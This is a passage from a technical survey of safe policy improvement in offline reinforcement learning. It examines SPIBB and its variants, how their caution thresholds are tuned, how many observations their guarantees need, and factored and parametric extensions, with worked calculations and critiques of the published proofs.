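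The proof starts from the identity in the previous section, which writes the gain over the baseline as a sum over states of d(s) · (π − π₀) · Q₀, where d(s) counts the new policy's discounted visits and Q₀ is the true value under the baseline. It then splits Q₀ into the estimate Q̂ and the estimate's error. The part with Q̂ can't be negative, because of the added condition. In the other part, the error for each pair is at most e(s,a) · Gmax with probability 1 − δ, where Gmax bounds the size of any return. The budget limits the loss in each state to ε · Gmax, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

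ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π₀, M) − εGmax / (1 − γ)

Unlike SPIBB's argument, this one applies the statistical inequality directly to logged returns, so it avoids the gap between complete runs and the estimated model. It also needs to bound only one number for each state-action pair instead of a whole distribution over next states, which removes the factor 2^|S| from the error bound. For the 25-state grid at δ = 0.05, e(s,a) is about 4.07/√N(s,a); with the factor, it would be about 7.16/√N(s,a).

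However, the theorem requires independent returns, which fails when a trajectory visits the same state-action pair twice, because the return from the second visit is part of the return from the first. Using only the first visit in each trajectory would fix this but discard some data. The bound on the loss is also small only when the budget ε is tiny. At γ = 0.95, limiting the loss to 5% of Gmax requires ε = 0.0025, while the benchmarks below used ε = 1 or 2.

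Scholl and colleagues also proposed a version without a proof, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which combines Soft-SPIBB with the idea behind Π≤b-SPIBB. It charges the budget only for raising an action's probability:

Σ e(s,a) · max( 0, π(a | s) − π₀(a | s) ) ≤ ε

Lowering the probability of an uncertain action is free, so the whole budget is available for the actions that gain.

### The 2022 benchmark

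Scholl and colleagues compared nine methods in 10,000 runs on each of two problems. The first was the random 50-state environments with a strong baseline and an added goal. The second was Wet Chicken, in which a boat drifts on a 5 × 5 grid of river positions above a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but going over the waterfall sends it back to the start. The current and turbulence vary across the river, so the boat's movement is much less predictable in some positions than in others.

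The Wet Chicken baseline is a policy written by hand, as an engineer might write it, without using the transition probabilities or the best policy. It heads for the middle of the river and paddles back whenever it is there, but acts at random 10% of the time. Its performance is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 43.1 for the best one.

The SPIBB algorithms ranked in the same order on both problems. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Approx-Soft-SPIBB came second, slightly ahead of the provably safe Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and the two original SPIBB algorithms came last. At these settings, using the provably safe version instead of Approx-Soft-SPIBB reduced performance only slightly, but its proof also guaranteed nothing.

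Methods that penalise uncertain actions generally performed better on average than the SPIBB family, and RaMDP had the best average on Wet Chicken, but they did worse in the worst 1% of runs. DUIPI was an exception on the random environments, where it outperformed the SPIBB family when the logs were large, but it did poorly on Wet Chicken, apparently because it estimated the variances badly. Basic offline learning did worse than several of the cautious methods even on average, so allowing for uncertainty can help even a user who doesn't care about the worst case.

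### Who chooses the threshold?

Every method in these comparisons except basic offline learning has a setting that controls its caution, and the researchers chose it by trying many values and measuring the resulting policies in the true environment. Scholl and colleagues arrived at these:

| Method | Setting | Random environments | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | κ | 0.05 | 2 |
| DUIPI | ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
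| R-MIN | N∧ | 3 | 3 |
| SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB | N∧ | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 1 | 0.5 |

An operator with only a log can't test settings in the true environment. If they could, they wouldn't need safe policy improvement. The results therefore show that each of these problems has a safe and useful setting, but not that an operator would find it from the log.

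Tuning for performance also led to settings where the methods' guarantees provide no useful assurance. All the Soft-SPIBB variants used δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time. DUIPI's ξ = 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of 54%. In the 2019 grid experiment, HCPI ran at a confidence of 10%. For SPIBB with a threshold of 10 on the random environments, the theorem's margin at δ = 0.05 is more than 100 times the largest possible loss. The good results in the worst 1% of runs are therefore purely empirical, both for SPIBB and for the variants without a proof.

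How far these results carry over to a new problem depends on the parameter setting. RaMDP's penalty, κ, is in units of reward, so it has to change whenever the rewards do, but adjusting for the scale of the rewards isn't enough. A κ of 0.003 worked on the grid but was clearly unsafe on the random environments, even though the reward for reaching the goal was 1 in both. SPIBB's threshold is a count, which has no units, and the thresholds used on two very different problems were similar. Π≤b-SPIBB was also safe with a single threshold at every baseline quality and log size in the random-environment test. Each run used a new environment, so the threshold can't have been fitted to any one of them, but all the environments had the same size, number of actions and kind of reward.

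A threshold that works on one problem can fail on another. In the first section's example, twenty poor actions competed with one familiar action. With nine trials of each, a poor action looked best in 40% of logs. At the Wet Chicken threshold of 7, SPIBB would treat all of them as well observed, and in those logs it would give all the probability to a poor action, halving the success rate. At a threshold of 10, it would keep the baseline. The right threshold depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how many actions compete, but the rule for choosing uncertain pairs includes neither.

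A user could instead test each setting on held-out logs, as HCPI does, but this brings back the multiple-testing problem and the huge importance weights over long horizons. The user could also tune on artificial logs generated from the estimated model. This would show how noise affects the method in an environment like the estimated one, but the model may be wrong about the rare state-action pairs that the threshold is meant to handle.

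Researchers still mostly set the threshold by hand. In their 2026 experiments, Galesloot and colleagues used 7 for Wet Chicken and 3 for their other three problems, including random environments, for which the 2022 search had chosen 10. There may be no single right threshold even when the true environment is known. Nadjahi and colleagues found that SPIBB's safety declined as its average performance improved, and they picked 10 as a compromise. An operator has to make the same trade-off without seeing how the threshold affects either one.

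A practical advantage of the SPIBB family is that too much caution only loses the improvement, because the new policy approaches the baseline as the threshold rises or the budget shrinks to zero. Too much caution can be harmful in RaMDP, where too large a penalty made the policies avoid the goal.

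## How many observations does the guarantee need?

SPIBB's safety theorem links three numbers: the threshold N∧, the error probability δ and the allowed loss ζ. The experiments in the previous section chose N∧ by trial and error. A user could instead decide how much loss is acceptable and how often the guarantee may fail, then calculate how many observations a state-action pair needs before the policy may change there. With the estimated gain set to zero, Wienhöft and colleagues get

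N∧ = 32Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ )

### The count for a small grid

For a grid with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the fraction is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is about 24.9. N∧ is therefore about 32 million.

That count is for a single state-action pair. If the log covered all 100 pairs evenly, it would need 3.2 billion steps, which would take about a century at one decision per second. SPIBB needs to reach that count only for the pairs it changes, but the baseline may rarely take those actions. An action that the baseline takes 1% of the time reaches the count only after 3.2 billion visits to its state. If the operator could try the new policy instead, about 115 trajectories would be enough to bound its performance to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, since returns in this grid lie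 between 0 and 1.

The inputs affect the count very differently:

- **Allowed loss.** Halving ζ quadruples the count. Only the ratio of ζ to Vmax matters, so changing the units of reward has no effect.
- **Discount factor.** Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the count by 25, to about 800 million, even with Vmax unchanged.
- **Error probability.** Lowering δ from 10% to 0.1% adds only 18%, because δ is inside the logarithm.
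- **Actions.** Doubling the number of actions adds about 3%, for the same reason.
- **States.** The term 2^|S| contributes |S| ln 2 to the logarithm, which is 17.3 of the 24.9 here. The count therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of states, and a problem with 100 states needs about 100 million observations per pair.

The guarantee needs fewer observations when the estimated gain is larger. To guarantee no loss, the margin for model errors must be no larger than the estimated gain, so the gain replaces ζ in the formula. In the grid from the 2019 experiments, the best policy beats the baseline by 0.2. Guaranteeing no loss with an estimated gain of that size would take about 8 million observations of each pair that SPIBB changes.

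### What a threshold of 20 guarantees

The formula also works in reverse. In the same grid, a threshold of 20 gives a margin of

(4 / 0.05) · √( (2/20) × 24.9 ) ≈ 126

Setting Vmax to 1 limits performance to between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 2 worse than another. The theorem then guarantees only that the new policy is at most about 126 worse than the baseline, which is vacuous because it is true of every policy. The margin doesn't fall to 2 until the threshold reaches about 80,000. With any lower threshold, the guarantee is still vacuous unless subtracting the estimated gain brings the margin below 2.

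This is why researchers set N∧ by hand. Engelen and colleagues take this practice as evidence that existing SPI methods need too many samples.

Delgrange and colleagues call the required number "gigantic" and argue that this approach is ill-suited to complex settings. They note that the number grows exponentially with the length of the encoding of γ and ζ. Each extra 9 in γ (0.9, 0.99, 0.999) multiplies the number by 100, as does each extra decimal place in ζ.

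### Testing guarantees that say something

In most experiments, researchers choose settings for performance. Scholl and colleagues also ran a test with settings chosen to make the guarantees informative. They used Wet Chicken, the river problem with 25 states and five actions, and a baseline that acts at random 20% of the time and scores 29.5. They wanted a guarantee that the new policy would score at least 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline. This is a weak requirement, because a policy that chooses every action at random scores 20.7.

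They had to leave SPIBB out. They calculated that it would need a threshold of 1,832,114, so it would always return the baseline unless the log had far more than 10 million observations. The true requirement is slightly higher. The theorem gives about 2.07 million at their stated δ of 0.05, and their figure matches δ = 0.95 instead. (Their printed formula also has Vmax where it should have Vmax².)

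That left two methods, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and DUIPI. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, has a guarantee that depends on its error budget ε, and ε = 0.01 gives the level of 21.5. Scholl and colleagues ran it with two error bounds. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the count. The other is an empirical Bernstein bound, the kind HCPI uses, which is tighter when the logged returns vary little. DUIPI calculates its guaranteed level from the estimated variance of each action's value, so the level rises as the log grows. Scholl and colleagues chose settings for which each guarantee should hold in at least 99% of runs, and did 10,000 runs. The table shows the mean performance in the worst 1% of runs, with DUIPI's guaranteed level in the last column.

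| Steps in the log | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Bernstein | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The best possible policy scores 43.1. After a million steps, the Hoeffding version had gained only 2.6 points over the baseline in its worst runs, and its guarantee still allowed a loss of 8. The gain is small because the budget limits how far the policy can move from the baseline. A million steps over 125 pairs is an average of 8,000 observations per pair, and at that count a budget of 0.01 lets the policy move only about 10% of the probability from one action to another. Tightening the guarantee to 25.5 halves the budget, and performance after a million steps drops to 30.9 with Hoeffding's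 inequality and 33.2 with the Bernstein bound.

Requiring more confidence lowered the scores much less, as one would expect from the formula for N∧. With δ = 0.001, the two versions still scored 31.9 and 34.9.

DUIPI's results look far better. With up to 50,000 steps, it only reproduced the baseline without its random actions, but from 500,000 steps, the performance it guaranteed was well above the baseline's actual performance. But that guarantee is only as reliable as DUIPI's simplifying assumptions. All the methods' guarantees held in every run, which Scholl and colleagues take as a sign that the bounds may be too loose. For DUIPI, this is evidence, though much weaker than a proof, that the assumptions did no harm in one problem with 25 states.

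### From many outcomes to two

Wienhöft and colleagues aimed to remove the largest part of the logarithm, the term 2^|S|. This term comes from Weissman's inequality, where the exponent is the largest number of next states an action can have. Without prior knowledge, an action could lead to any state, so the formula uses |S|.

Their idea is to replace each action that has many possible outcomes with a chain of choices that have two outcomes each. Suppose an action leads to state 1 with probability 0.5, state 2 with probability 0.3 and state 3 with probability 0.2. The chain has two links:

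1. The action leads to state 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise it leads to a new auxiliary state x.
2. From x, the process moves to state 2 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, or to state 3 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

The chain reaches state 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and state 3 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as before. The auxiliary state has only one action, no reward and no discount, so passing through it does not change a policy's performance.

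The log can go through the same conversion, which adds entries but no information. If ten trials of the action led to state 1 five times, state 2 three times and state 3 twice, the first link has ten observations, five that end in state 1 and five that continue to the second link. Of those five, three end in state 2 and two in state 3. The estimated probability of state 2 is 5/10 × 3/5 = 3/10, the same as in the original log.

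An action with k possible outcomes needs k − 2 auxiliary states. The converted problem, which Wienhöft and colleagues call a two-successor MDP, therefore has at most

|S| + |S||A|(|S| − 2) ≤ |S|²|A|

states. In the grid with 25 states, this is at most 2,325. The safety theorem for the converted problem has many more states in the logarithm, but each action has only two outcomes, so 2² = 4 replaces 2^|S|. The term inside the logarithm becomes

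2 × |S|²|A| × |A| × 4 / δ = 8|S|²|A|² / δ

and the threshold is

N∧ = 32Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

Engelen and colleagues reprint this formula with ζ in place of ζ², which at ζ = 0.1 would make the count a tenth of the correct value.

The conversion is needed only in the proof, because it preserves both the true and the estimated performance of every policy. The user runs SPIBB on the original log with the new threshold.

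Two outcomes per link is the best choice for this argument, tied with three. Links with more outcomes need fewer auxiliary states but increase the term for the number of outcomes. With k outcomes per link, the logarithm depends on 2ᵏ/(k − 1), which equals 4 for k = 2 and k = 3 and is larger for every other k. Wienhöft and colleagues chose two because it also allows the tighter bound described below.

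For the grid, the logarithm falls from 24.9 to 13.6 and the threshold from 32 million to about 17 million. With 100 states, the threshold falls by a factor of 4.8, from about 100 million to 21 million. The paper gives a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but by its own formulas the factor reaches 10 only at about 250 states. The saving grows with the size of the problem because the new count depends on the logarithm of the number of states. The original formula gives a lower count only when 2^|S| is less than 4|S||A|, which happens when there are few states and many actions. With four actions, the new formula gives the lower count for seven or more states.

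### A weak step in the proof

The later links of a chain have fewer observations than the action they came from. In the example, the second link had five observations instead of ten. The last links of a long chain may have almost none. A bound that requires N∧ observations therefore doesn't apply to these later links.

Wienhöft and colleagues deal with this by treating every auxiliary state as uncertain. An option (a multi-step routine in SPIBB's proof) that starts at the first link must therefore run through the rest of the chain, so it can end in as many states as the original action could. But the proof gives the option only the two outcomes of the first link.

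The bound for two outcomes can be much too small when an action has many. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability and has been observed N times. The average L1 distance between the estimated and true probabilities is about 7.9/√N. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the two-outcome bound would put this distance below 5.7/√N with at least 90% probability. It can't hold for the full set of outcomes because even the average distance is larger.

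The theorem may still be true despite this. The L1 distance measures how much harm errors could do if the next states had the worst possible values. If those values were fixed before anyone saw the log, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality would bound the resulting error without any term for the number of next states. But SPIBB calculates the values from the same log. A different proof might overcome this, but for now the lower thresholds have weaker support than the original threshold, whose justification also has a gap.

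### The inverse-beta bound

With only two outcomes, a tighter bound can also replace Weissman's inequality. Let p be the unknown probability of the first outcome. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, and the log has k₁ cases of the first outcome and k₂ of the second, then p has a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. The error bound is the width of an interval that contains p with the required probability. This interval is widest when the observations split evenly, so the proof uses that case.

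With ten observations split evenly between two outcomes, the 95% interval for the probability of either one runs from about 0.23 to 0.77, a width of 0.53. Weissman's inequality gives an error bound of 0.86 from the same data.

The allowed loss becomes

ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) · (1 − 2q) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π₀, M̂) ]

where q is the point below which a beta distribution with both parameters equal to N∧/2 + 1 has probability δ/(2|S|²|A|²). The function that finds q is the inverse incomplete beta function, which gives the bound its name. No closed formula gives N∧ for a chosen ζ, but a computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

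This bound appears twice in the paper, with a factor of 2 in front of q in the summary table but not in the theorem. The table must be right, because q approaches 1/2 as the data grow. Without the factor of 2, the margin in the grid would never fall below 40, no matter how long the log was.

Calculated with ζ = δ = 0.1, four actions, γ = 0.95 and Vmax = 1, the required observations per pair are:

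| States | Original SPIBB | Two-successor | Inverse-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million | 27 million |

The inverse-beta bound also changes the meaning of the guarantee, because the bound is Bayesian while the rest of the argument is frequentist. Its interval contains p with the stated probability if p came from a uniform prior. This prior is also odd for the original action. If every link in a chain has a uniform prior, the first next state has an expected probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, although the order of the states is arbitrary. The prior hardly matters with millions of observations, but it can matter with the small thresholds that researchers use in experiments.

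### Lower thresholds in practice

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are still infeasible. Even with 100 states, they write, a user would need over 10 million observations per pair. They therefore tested the bounds indirectly. They picked a threshold for the original SPIBB by hand, calculated the ζ that it guarantees, and then found the thresholds at which the two new bounds guarantee the same ζ. Finally, they ran SPIBB with all three thresholds, 1,000 times for each log size. They did this for three starting thresholds in each of three problems. The lowest in each were:

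| Problem | States | Original SPIBB | Two-successor | Inverse-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Wet Chicken | 25 | 60 | 34 | 10 |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 600 | 43 | 12 |

The reduction is largest in Resource Gathering because it has the most states. In all three problems, SPIBB with the lower thresholds needed smaller logs to start improving on the baseline and to approach the best policy. In the gridworld, the policy began to improve with about half as much data under the inverse-beta threshold as under the original. The log sizes needed were roughly proportional to the thresholds, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

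These results show the benefit of a lower threshold more than the benefit of a tighter proof. In the gridworld, a threshold of 100 corresponds to a ζ of about 56, but the largest possible loss is 0.4, the baseline's entire performance. The guarantees for the three thresholds are equal, but all of them are empty. A user who sets thresholds by hand could have chosen 27 without the new theory, and earlier researchers had used even lower thresholds, 20 or less in the gridworld and 7 in Wet Chicken. The new bounds do offer a principled way to adjust a threshold to the size of a problem. A threshold that suits 25 states should be about 11 times as high for 376 states under the original formula, but only about 1.4 times as high under the two-successor formula.

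### How much of the demand is inherent?

Returning the baseline needs no data. Changing the policy safely does, and a simple problem shows how much it takes at the least.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good, and has a 95% chance of surviving each step under the baseline's setting. At γ = 0.95, the baseline's performance is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or about 10.3, and Vmax is 20. A user allows a loss of 2, a tenth of Vmax, as in the grid. A new setting with a survival rate of 92.5% would score about 8.2, just outside the allowed loss. The algorithm should reject that setting but be free to accept one that is as good as the baseline. Any method needs about 600 observations of the new setting to tell a survival rate of 92.5% from one of 95% with a 10% chance of error either way. SPIBB's formula for this problem, with two states and two actions, gives 7.4 million.

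Part of this difference comes from the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 instead, the baseline's survival rate is 99%, and the allowed loss is still a tenth of Vmax. The number of observations that any method needs rises about fivefold, to 3,200, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). SPIBB's count rises 25-fold, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)².

Minimax results for offline reinforcement learning give the number of observations that the best possible algorithm needs in the hardest problem of a given size, and they have the same dependence as the machine example. With rewards between 0 and 1, Vmax can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and the minimax number grows in proportion to 1/(ζ²(1 − γ)³), up to logarithmic factors. In the same case, the number from SPIBB's formula grows in proportion to 1/(ζ²(1 − γ)⁴). The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

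SPIBB's proof has this extra factor because it adds up the largest possible error at every step, as if each step could make the return uncertain by as much as Vmax. The steps can't all contribute that much, because the whole return lies between −Vmax and Vmax and its variance over all steps together is therefore at most Vmax². Sharper proofs use this limit on the total variance, which a bound based on L1 distances leaves out.

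The dependence on the number of states isn't inherent either. When the log covers all pairs equally, the minimax count per pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. This supports the kind of growth that Wienhöft and colleagues found, but not their proof. For the grid, the minimax rate is about 14,000 observations per pair, leaving out constant factors. Those constants can be large, so the figure indicates how the requirement scales and shouldn't be used as a threshold.

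The comparison with SPIBB isn't exact. Minimax results usually concern the gap to the best possible policy. A policy at most ζ worse than the best is also at most ζ worse than the baseline, so these results carry over to SPI, but only if the log has enough data on what the best policy does. SPIBB is meant for logs that lack this data, and its proof must also account for the uncertain actions that the new policy still takes.

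Some of the constant factor may also be avoidable, because Laroche and colleagues suspect that their margin is twice as large as necessary. If they are right, every count in this section's tables for SPIBB and its tighter bounds would fall to a quarter, and the best figure for the grid would be about 3 million. That is still far more data than most operators could collect. The 1/ζ² term would remain under any method, so reducing the allowed loss from 10% of Vmax to 1% takes 100 times as much data even at the minimax rate.

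In July 2025, Engelen and colleagues still described the inverse-beta bound as the best known. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues called the number of observations needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large". Both groups assume that the user knows something about the environment before looking at the log, instead of trying to tighten the general bound.

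## Can known structure of the environment replace data?

The counts in the previous section treat every state-action pair as a separate unknown, so even a thousand observations of one pair don't help estimate another. Engineers usually know more about the environment than this assumes. They may know which variables affect each other, that the same fault can occur in many states, or that an action can't have certain outcomes. This knowledge can reduce the data SPI needs, but it also adds new ways for the guarantee to fail.

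### States made of variables

A network of eight computers, each working or broken, has 2⁸ = 256 states, and every extra machine doubles that number. But if a machine's next condition depends only on the current conditions of itself and its two neighbours, there are 2³ = 8 cases to learn for that machine under each action.

A factored MDP expresses this by multiplying one probability per variable:

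P(s′ | s, a) = Π P( s′ᵢ | parents of variable i in s, a ), over all variables i

The parents of a variable are the variables that affect its next value. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) adapts SPIBB to this model. The user must know each variable's parents but doesn't need to know the probabilities. The paper's example is a heating system for three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature doesn't depend on the third room's. To predict that temperature, the algorithm can use every logged case in which the first two rooms had the same temperatures as now.

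Factored SPIBB counts observations of components. A component is one variable together with one setting of its parents and, usually, one action. A state-action pair is well observed only if all its components are. This requirement cancels the benefit in the three-room example, because the middle room's next temperature depends on all three rooms, so its parents have as many settings as there are states. The method helps when every variable has few parents, as in a long row of rooms.

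The theorem has the same form as SPIBB's. The allowed loss is

ζ = 4εVmax / (1 − γ) − estimated gain

provided that each component of variable i has at least

mᵢ = (2k² / ε²) · ln( |Q| 2^dᵢ / δ )

observations before the policy may change. Here k is the number of variables, dᵢ is the number of values that variable i can take, and |Q| is the number of components. The exponent dᵢ replaces |S|, which made SPIBB's count so large. The new factor k² is the price. The errors of the k components add up, so each must be within ε/k for the total to be within ε.

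The table compares the two requirements for computer networks at δ = 0.05 and ε = 1. It assumes that an action restarts one machine or none and that the log covers all cases evenly.

| | 8 machines | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| States | 256 | 1 million |
| SPIBB: observations per pair | 380 | 1.5 million |
| Factored SPIBB: observations per component | 1,400 | 10,000 |
| SPIBB: total steps | 870,000 | 3 × 10¹³ |
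| Factored SPIBB: total steps | 99,000 | 1.7 million |

In the small network, a component needs more observations than a pair does, but these accumulate faster because 32 states share each component. The saving becomes much larger with more machines, but the guarantee still requires a lot of data. With ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1 and no estimated gain, ε must be 0.00125, which multiplies every count by 640,000.

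For their experiments, Simão and Spaan therefore searched for the lowest thresholds that stayed safe in practice, between 10 and 50. One test was Taxi, in which a taxi on a grid collects and delivers a passenger. It has 500 states and four variables. These are the results over 1,000 runs with logs of 50 trajectories, where 99% of runs scored above the 1% quantile:

| Method | Mean | 1% quantile |
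|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| Basic offline learning | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Basic offline learning, factored model | 5.6 | −4.7 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Factored Π≤b-SPIBB | −1.1 | −4.3 |

At this log size, knowing the structure helped more than copying the baseline did. Basic offline learning with the factored model had the best average performance, and even its bad runs performed far better than the baseline. But with only a few trajectories, it produced policies worse than the baseline, while the factored SPIBB algorithms stayed safe.

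Unlike SPIBB, Factored SPIBB can also improve a deterministic baseline, because the log may include trials of an action in other states with the same parent values. When Simão and Spaan used a deterministic baseline on the eight-machine network, only the factored methods improved on it. The algorithm still lists every state, so it reduces the data needed but not the computation. Later work on planners for factored multi-agent systems addresses this problem.

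The same idea works for robust MDPs. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) bounds the error of each component separately and gives a high-confidence bound on worst-case performance that holds after any number of observations.

### Learning which variables matter

In a system with many variables, even an expert may not be able to list every parent of each variable. The follow-up *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) requires only the maximum number of parents a variable can have. Its algorithm then considers every set of that many variables as a candidate set of parents.

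They tried two ways of choosing among the candidate sets. The k-meteorologists method uses each set to predict the logged outcomes. Once two sets' predictions have differed often enough, it discards the set with the larger squared error. The other method looks for a set whose predictions stay the same when further variables are added, since the true parents make all others irrelevant. If the method being used can't produce a prediction for a state-action pair, the algorithm treats that pair as uncertain and copies the baseline. The theorem gives the same ζ as before, as long as every prediction the method does make is accurate with high probability.

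In a simulated stock-trading problem, the version given the structure found the best policy with about 50 trajectories, compared with 200 for the k-meteorologists version and 10,000 for SPIBB. In Taxi, whose variables don't separate well, both structure-learning versions were slightly more cautious than SPIBB, so learning the structure didn't help. The evidence on safety is limited because each experiment had only 50 repetitions and Simão and Spaan again tuned the settings to keep the results safe.

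### One probability in many states

Engelen and colleagues use knowledge of which transitions depend on the same unknown probability. In their version of the 5 × 5 grid, every move goes in the intended direction with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. A parametric MDP labels each transition with a formula such as p or (1 − p)/3 and leaves p unknown. Two state-action pairs are equivalent if their transitions have the same set of formulas.

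Their algorithm, parametric SPIBB (pSPIBB), pools the counts of equivalent pairs:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ N(q,b,q′) / Σ N(q,b)

Both sums run over the pairs (q,b) equivalent to (s,a), and q′ is the next state whose formula matches that of s′. A pair is now uncertain only if the pooled count, Σ N(q,b), is below N∧. When several next states share a formula, as the three slips do, the algorithm first groups them in an auxiliary state, much as in the two-successor conversion.

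For example, three equivalent pairs might have these counts:

| Pair | Times taken | Moved as intended | Separate estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 160 | 117 | 0.73 |
| Pooled | 203 | 150 | 0.74 |

At a threshold of 200, SPIBB treats all three pairs as uncertain. With pooling, all three are well observed, and the estimate for the first pair falls from 1.00 to a more credible 0.74. If all 100 pairs in a grid share p, pSPIBB can change the policy everywhere after 200 steps, while SPIBB needs at least 20,000.

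Pooling requires the probabilities to have identical formulas. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) also handles different formulas by translating each confidence interval into a constraint on the parameters they share. Suppose one action succeeds with probability p and another with probability p/2. If the logged data give confidence intervals of 0.6 to 0.9 for the first and 0.25 to 0.40 for the second, then p must be between 0.6 and 0.8, which raises the second action's lower limit to 0.3. This can narrow the interval even for an action with no observations. The resulting policies have a guaranteed minimum performance, but safe policy improvement would also need a comparison with the baseline.

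### Why pooling weakens the safety proof

Engelen and colleagues write that SPIBB's proof still holds with pooling because pooling only merges identical experiments. Simão and Spaan likewise reuse the proof with their new error bound. But the proof also relies on each observation of an action being followed by a logged run of the baseline. With pooling, most of these observations and the runs that follow them may come from other parts of the environment.

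In the earlier example, left succeeds 60% of the time, while right always leads to a state where the baseline is equally likely to choose action b, which succeeds 60% of the time, or c, which succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose the baseline has gone right only twice, trying b and c once each, so SPIBB treats right as uncertain. All deterministic moves have the same formula, however, so pSPIBB treats right as well-observed if the log has enough other deterministic moves.

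The probability that both single trials succeed is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. When they do, the estimated value of going right is 100%, so pSPIBB always goes right and the true success rate falls from 60% to 45%. A higher threshold doesn't prevent this, because a longer trajectory can include any number of certain moves elsewhere. The theorem therefore fails for pSPIBB even when the assumed structure is correct. One repair would be to require N∧ direct observations of any action that can lead to uncertain pairs.

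### Deleting actions before seeing any data

Sometimes knowing which outcomes are possible is enough to rule out an action. Engelen and colleagues compute two values for each state. The lower value L assumes that an opponent chooses the next state, and the upper value U assumes that a helper does:

L(s) = max over a of min over s′ of [ r(s,a) + γL(s′) ]

U(s) = max over a of max over s′ of [ r(s,a) + γU(s′) ]

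Here s′ ranges over the possible next states, so neither value depends on the probabilities. The true value of the best policy lies between them. If

L(s) > max over s′ of [ r(s,a) + γU(s′) ]

then even the best case for action a is worse than what another choice guarantees. No optimal policy takes a in state s, and the algorithm deletes it.

In the paper's example, γ = 0.95 and the starting state has three actions:

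- **Action a** guarantees at least 0.
- **Action b** is worth at most 0.
- **Action c** leads to one of two states, each followed by a loss of 10 per step forever. That endless loss is worth −10/0.05 = −200, so the two states are worth −191 and −195. The best case for c is −1 + 0.95 × (−191), or about −182.

The test deletes c. It doesn't delete b, because the best case for b only ties with the worst case for a. But after action a, the process can be made certain to reach a transition that is better than the worst case, whatever the probabilities. The expected value of a is therefore above 0, and a second version of the test deletes b too.

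Deletion helps SPIBB because the new policy no longer has to keep taking poor actions that have few trials in the log. But the guarantee can fail because the test concerns optimal policies, while SPIBB's policy has to copy the baseline on uncertain state-action pairs.

Suppose that stopping gives a reward of 0.5, while continuing leads to a second state with two actions. The safe action gives 0.6, and the gamble gives 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0. Ignoring discounting, continuing and then playing safe guarantees 0.6, so the test deletes stopping. It keeps the gamble, which can give 1. The baseline stops 90% of the time and takes each action in the second state half the time, so its average return is 0.485. In 2,000 trajectories, it tries each of those two actions about 100 times. With a threshold of 150, SPIBB must therefore copy the baseline in the second state. Because stopping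 was deleted, the new policy always continues, and its average return falls to 0.35. Without the deletion, SPIBB would have chosen to stop and received 0.5.

This loss can occur even when the log is representative, and it persists if the threshold and the log grow together. A safer test would compare the action's best case with the worst case of taking another action and then following the baseline, though it would delete fewer actions.

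### An exact test with a solver

The lower and upper values don't reflect how the probabilities relate to each other. In another of the paper's examples, one action reaches a state worth 200 with probability p, and the other reaches it with probability p². Otherwise, both lead to a state worth −50. The first action is better for every p between 0 and 1, but the test deletes neither because their ranges of possible values overlap.

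An exact test can use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be met. The constraints describe the values of all states and actions as functions of the unknown probabilities. The solver searches for probabilities that would make the action worth taking. If there are none, the algorithm can delete the action.

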